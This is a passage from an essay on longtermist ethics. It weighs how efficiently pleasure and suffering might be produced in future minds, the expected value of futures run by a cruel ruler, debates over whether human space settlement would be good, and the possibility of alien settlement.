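The table is based on the assumption that a happy mind and a suffering mind need the same resources. If a suffering mind needs fewer, suffering could make up a large share of all experiences while using only a small share of resources.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) argues that they should be. He imagines "hedonium", computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and "dolorium", its equivalent for pain. In humans, the pain of a deadly injury may be greater than the pleasure of an orgasm, but Shulman attributes this to evolution. An animal that dies loses all its future offspring, while a single sex act produces at most a few. Designers of hedonium wouldn't be trying to keep an animal alive, so they could set pleasure to its maximum. He concludes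 that "even quite weak benevolence" could be enough to make the future good, as long as it leads to more hedonium than dolorium.

One commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that stimulating a nerve is enough to cause horrific pain, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that these too are facts about evolved animals. An injury happens in one place and is easy to detect, so evolution could connect certain nerves fairly directly to pain, but artificial minds don't need the same connections.

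Another commenter thought the amounts of hedonium and dolorium might rise together, because if powerful groups want to create bliss, their rivals can threaten to create agony. If nobody powerful cares about bliss or agony, there will be little of either. Someone then asked whether threats of extreme torture would really be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

Knutsson doubts that the comparison makes sense. He points out that nobody could say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what a unit of each is. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a person can notice, but a machine built to experience as many of these as possible might not seem to be suffering badly. Knutsson adds that even if the finished machines were equally efficient, a machine for pain might be easier to design.

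Pleasure may also never be as good as the worst pain is bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* considers the view that we seek pleasure mainly to get rid of bothersome needs and desires. If this is right, nothing is better than perfect contentment, so matter optimised for pleasure (hedonium) could never be as good as matter optimised for suffering (dolorium) is bad.

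Shulman's argument is about pleasure, but many people also want friendship, freedom, knowledge and real contact with other people in the future. They wouldn't be impressed by a galaxy of what one writer calls "rats on heroin". The other things they value probably need much more computation than pleasure does. Friends need memories and lives of their own, but a mind can be in agony while alone, without choices and repeating the same moment forever. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of intense mindless pleasure might be good, but not very good, while a world of intense pain would be terrible.

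If a good life needs *k* times the resources of an equally intense bad one, the limits in the table fall by a factor of *k*. When *k* is 100, a future that spends 0.01% of its resources on suffering is worse than nothing at any exchange rate above about 100, instead of 10,000.

Some participants in the s-risk discussion thought a terrible future might be a million times as bad as a good one would be good. Christiano disagreed, guessing that there was probably more than a 25% chance that good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. Suppose the worst future is worth −1,000,000, and the best is worth 1,000,000 if good things can be produced as efficiently and only 1 if they can't. With a 25% chance of equal efficiency, the best future has an expected value of about 250,000, so the worst future is only about four times as bad as the best is good. Averaging the two possible ratios would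 instead give about 750,000. Christiano's method of averaging the values seems right here, because the amount of agony a computer can produce presumably doesn't depend on how efficiently it could produce friendship.

Differences in efficiency matter most for suffering that someone produces deliberately. A worker who suffers because it helps him learn is built to work, so he probably suffers much less per unit of resources than a mind designed for agony. This helps Habryka's argument, since a ruler who made minds purely for bliss could create enough of it to outweigh the suffering of a great many such workers. But Habryka expects rulers to want people who are happy "in specifically human ways", and those people might need as many resources as the workers.

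### How unlikely bad futures change the average

Some well-known effective altruists have privately estimated that the future will contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Critics answer that nobody can be so confident. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the ratio is a million to one, and a 1% chance of an equally large future in which half of all minds suffer. Expected happiness is then only about 200 times expected suffering, and nearly all the expected suffering comes from the unlikely future.

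The same arithmetic applies to Habryka's guess that there is a 3% chance that Putin has a taste for torture. If Putin would use all his resources for torture in that case and otherwise create a future without suffering, the expected ratio of happy to suffering minds is 97 to 3, or about 32 to one. Anyone with an exchange rate above 32 should then prefer an empty future. If he would use only 1% of his resources for torture, the ratio would be about 3,300 to one.

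Habryka could therefore be right that a future under Putin would probably be good, and the gamble could still be bad by the standards of someone who gives suffering only moderately more weight than happiness. How bad it is depends on what a cruel ruler would do with his resources. As discussed earlier, he might run out of time or interest long before he had filled a galaxy with suffering.

### What survivors would care about

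Effective altruists have had a similar debate about whether human survival would be good on average. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) argues that it would. The paper assumes that creating happy beings is good, and compares our descendants' wishes for others with the wishes we would have after ideal reflection. The two could be parallel, orthogonal (our descendants value things we are neutral about) or anti-parallel (they value exactly what we consider harmful). Brauner and Grosse-Holz think anti-parallel wishes are very unlikely, because there are so many other things to value.

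Brauner and Grosse-Holz's reasoning resembles Habryka's about high-dimensional values, but they worry more about side effects. Future people might use digital minds as tools and harm them without wishing to, as farmers harm animals. Even so, they expect that "a little concern" for these minds could do much to prevent such harm, since the people making them would probably prefer them to be happy. They also expect people to create far more minds designed for happiness than minds designed for suffering. They conclude that the expected value of settling space is negative only for people who give suffering relatively strong priority.

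A simple projection of the present gave them a less clear answer. They estimated the welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals in a civilisation like ours that had spread through space. The total was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human counts for a ten-thousandth of a human by the first method and a hundredth by the second, so the second gives far more weight to small wild animals, whose lives may be mostly bad.

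A detailed reply in 2021 challenged their assumptions about concern. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any great increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming came later. Digital minds may be even harder to sympathise with than chickens. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* likewise notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for artificial minds that we regard mainly as tools.

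In the reply, the critic also argues that civilisations that last will tend to value life and growth, so even well-meaning descendants might increase suffering by creating more beings. In one calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz had assumed that our descendants would devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic aims as to the opposite. The critic thought the ratio should be ten to one at most. Neither ratio is based on data. If those were the only effects, and resources were equally effective for both aims, the future would be good for people with exchange rates below 40 on Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate and below 10 on the critic's.

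Brauner and Grosse-Holz see fairly little value in waiting to see how humanity's values develop and letting our descendants decide not to settle space if it would cause too much suffering. Cruel or indifferent descendants would settle it anyway, and those who cared enough about suffering to stop would probably have settled space in a fairly humane way.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) defends the more sceptical position that we appear to be largely or completely ignorant about whether the long-term future is good on balance. It argues that under a strong form of this ignorance, reducing extinction risk is less cost-effective than giving to certain global health charities.

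### Whether the alternative would be empty

Habryka compares a ruler's future with one that is basically empty, but if humans died out, another species or an alien civilisation might settle the same stars. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this would probably be worse than human settlement, because our considered values are likely to have more in common with our descendants' than with aliens'. So even someone who expects human settlement to be bad might prefer it to the alternative.

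According to the 2021 reply, someone who thinks human settlement of space would be bad should still prefer human survival only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. Here *p* is the chance that others would settle space if humans died out, and *x* is how many times as bad as ours their settlement would be. If *p* is 40%, their settlement would have to be more than 2.5 times as bad. The requirement is probably stricter, because the others would start millions or billions of years later and reach fewer stars.

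Nobody knows either number. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* collects arguments from existing discussions without endorsing them. One is that humans seem unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, so they may be more compassionate than other intelligent species. Another is that a civilisation descended from humans might cause more suffering than others, because it would contain beings who can feel and because its enemies might deliberately attack what it values.
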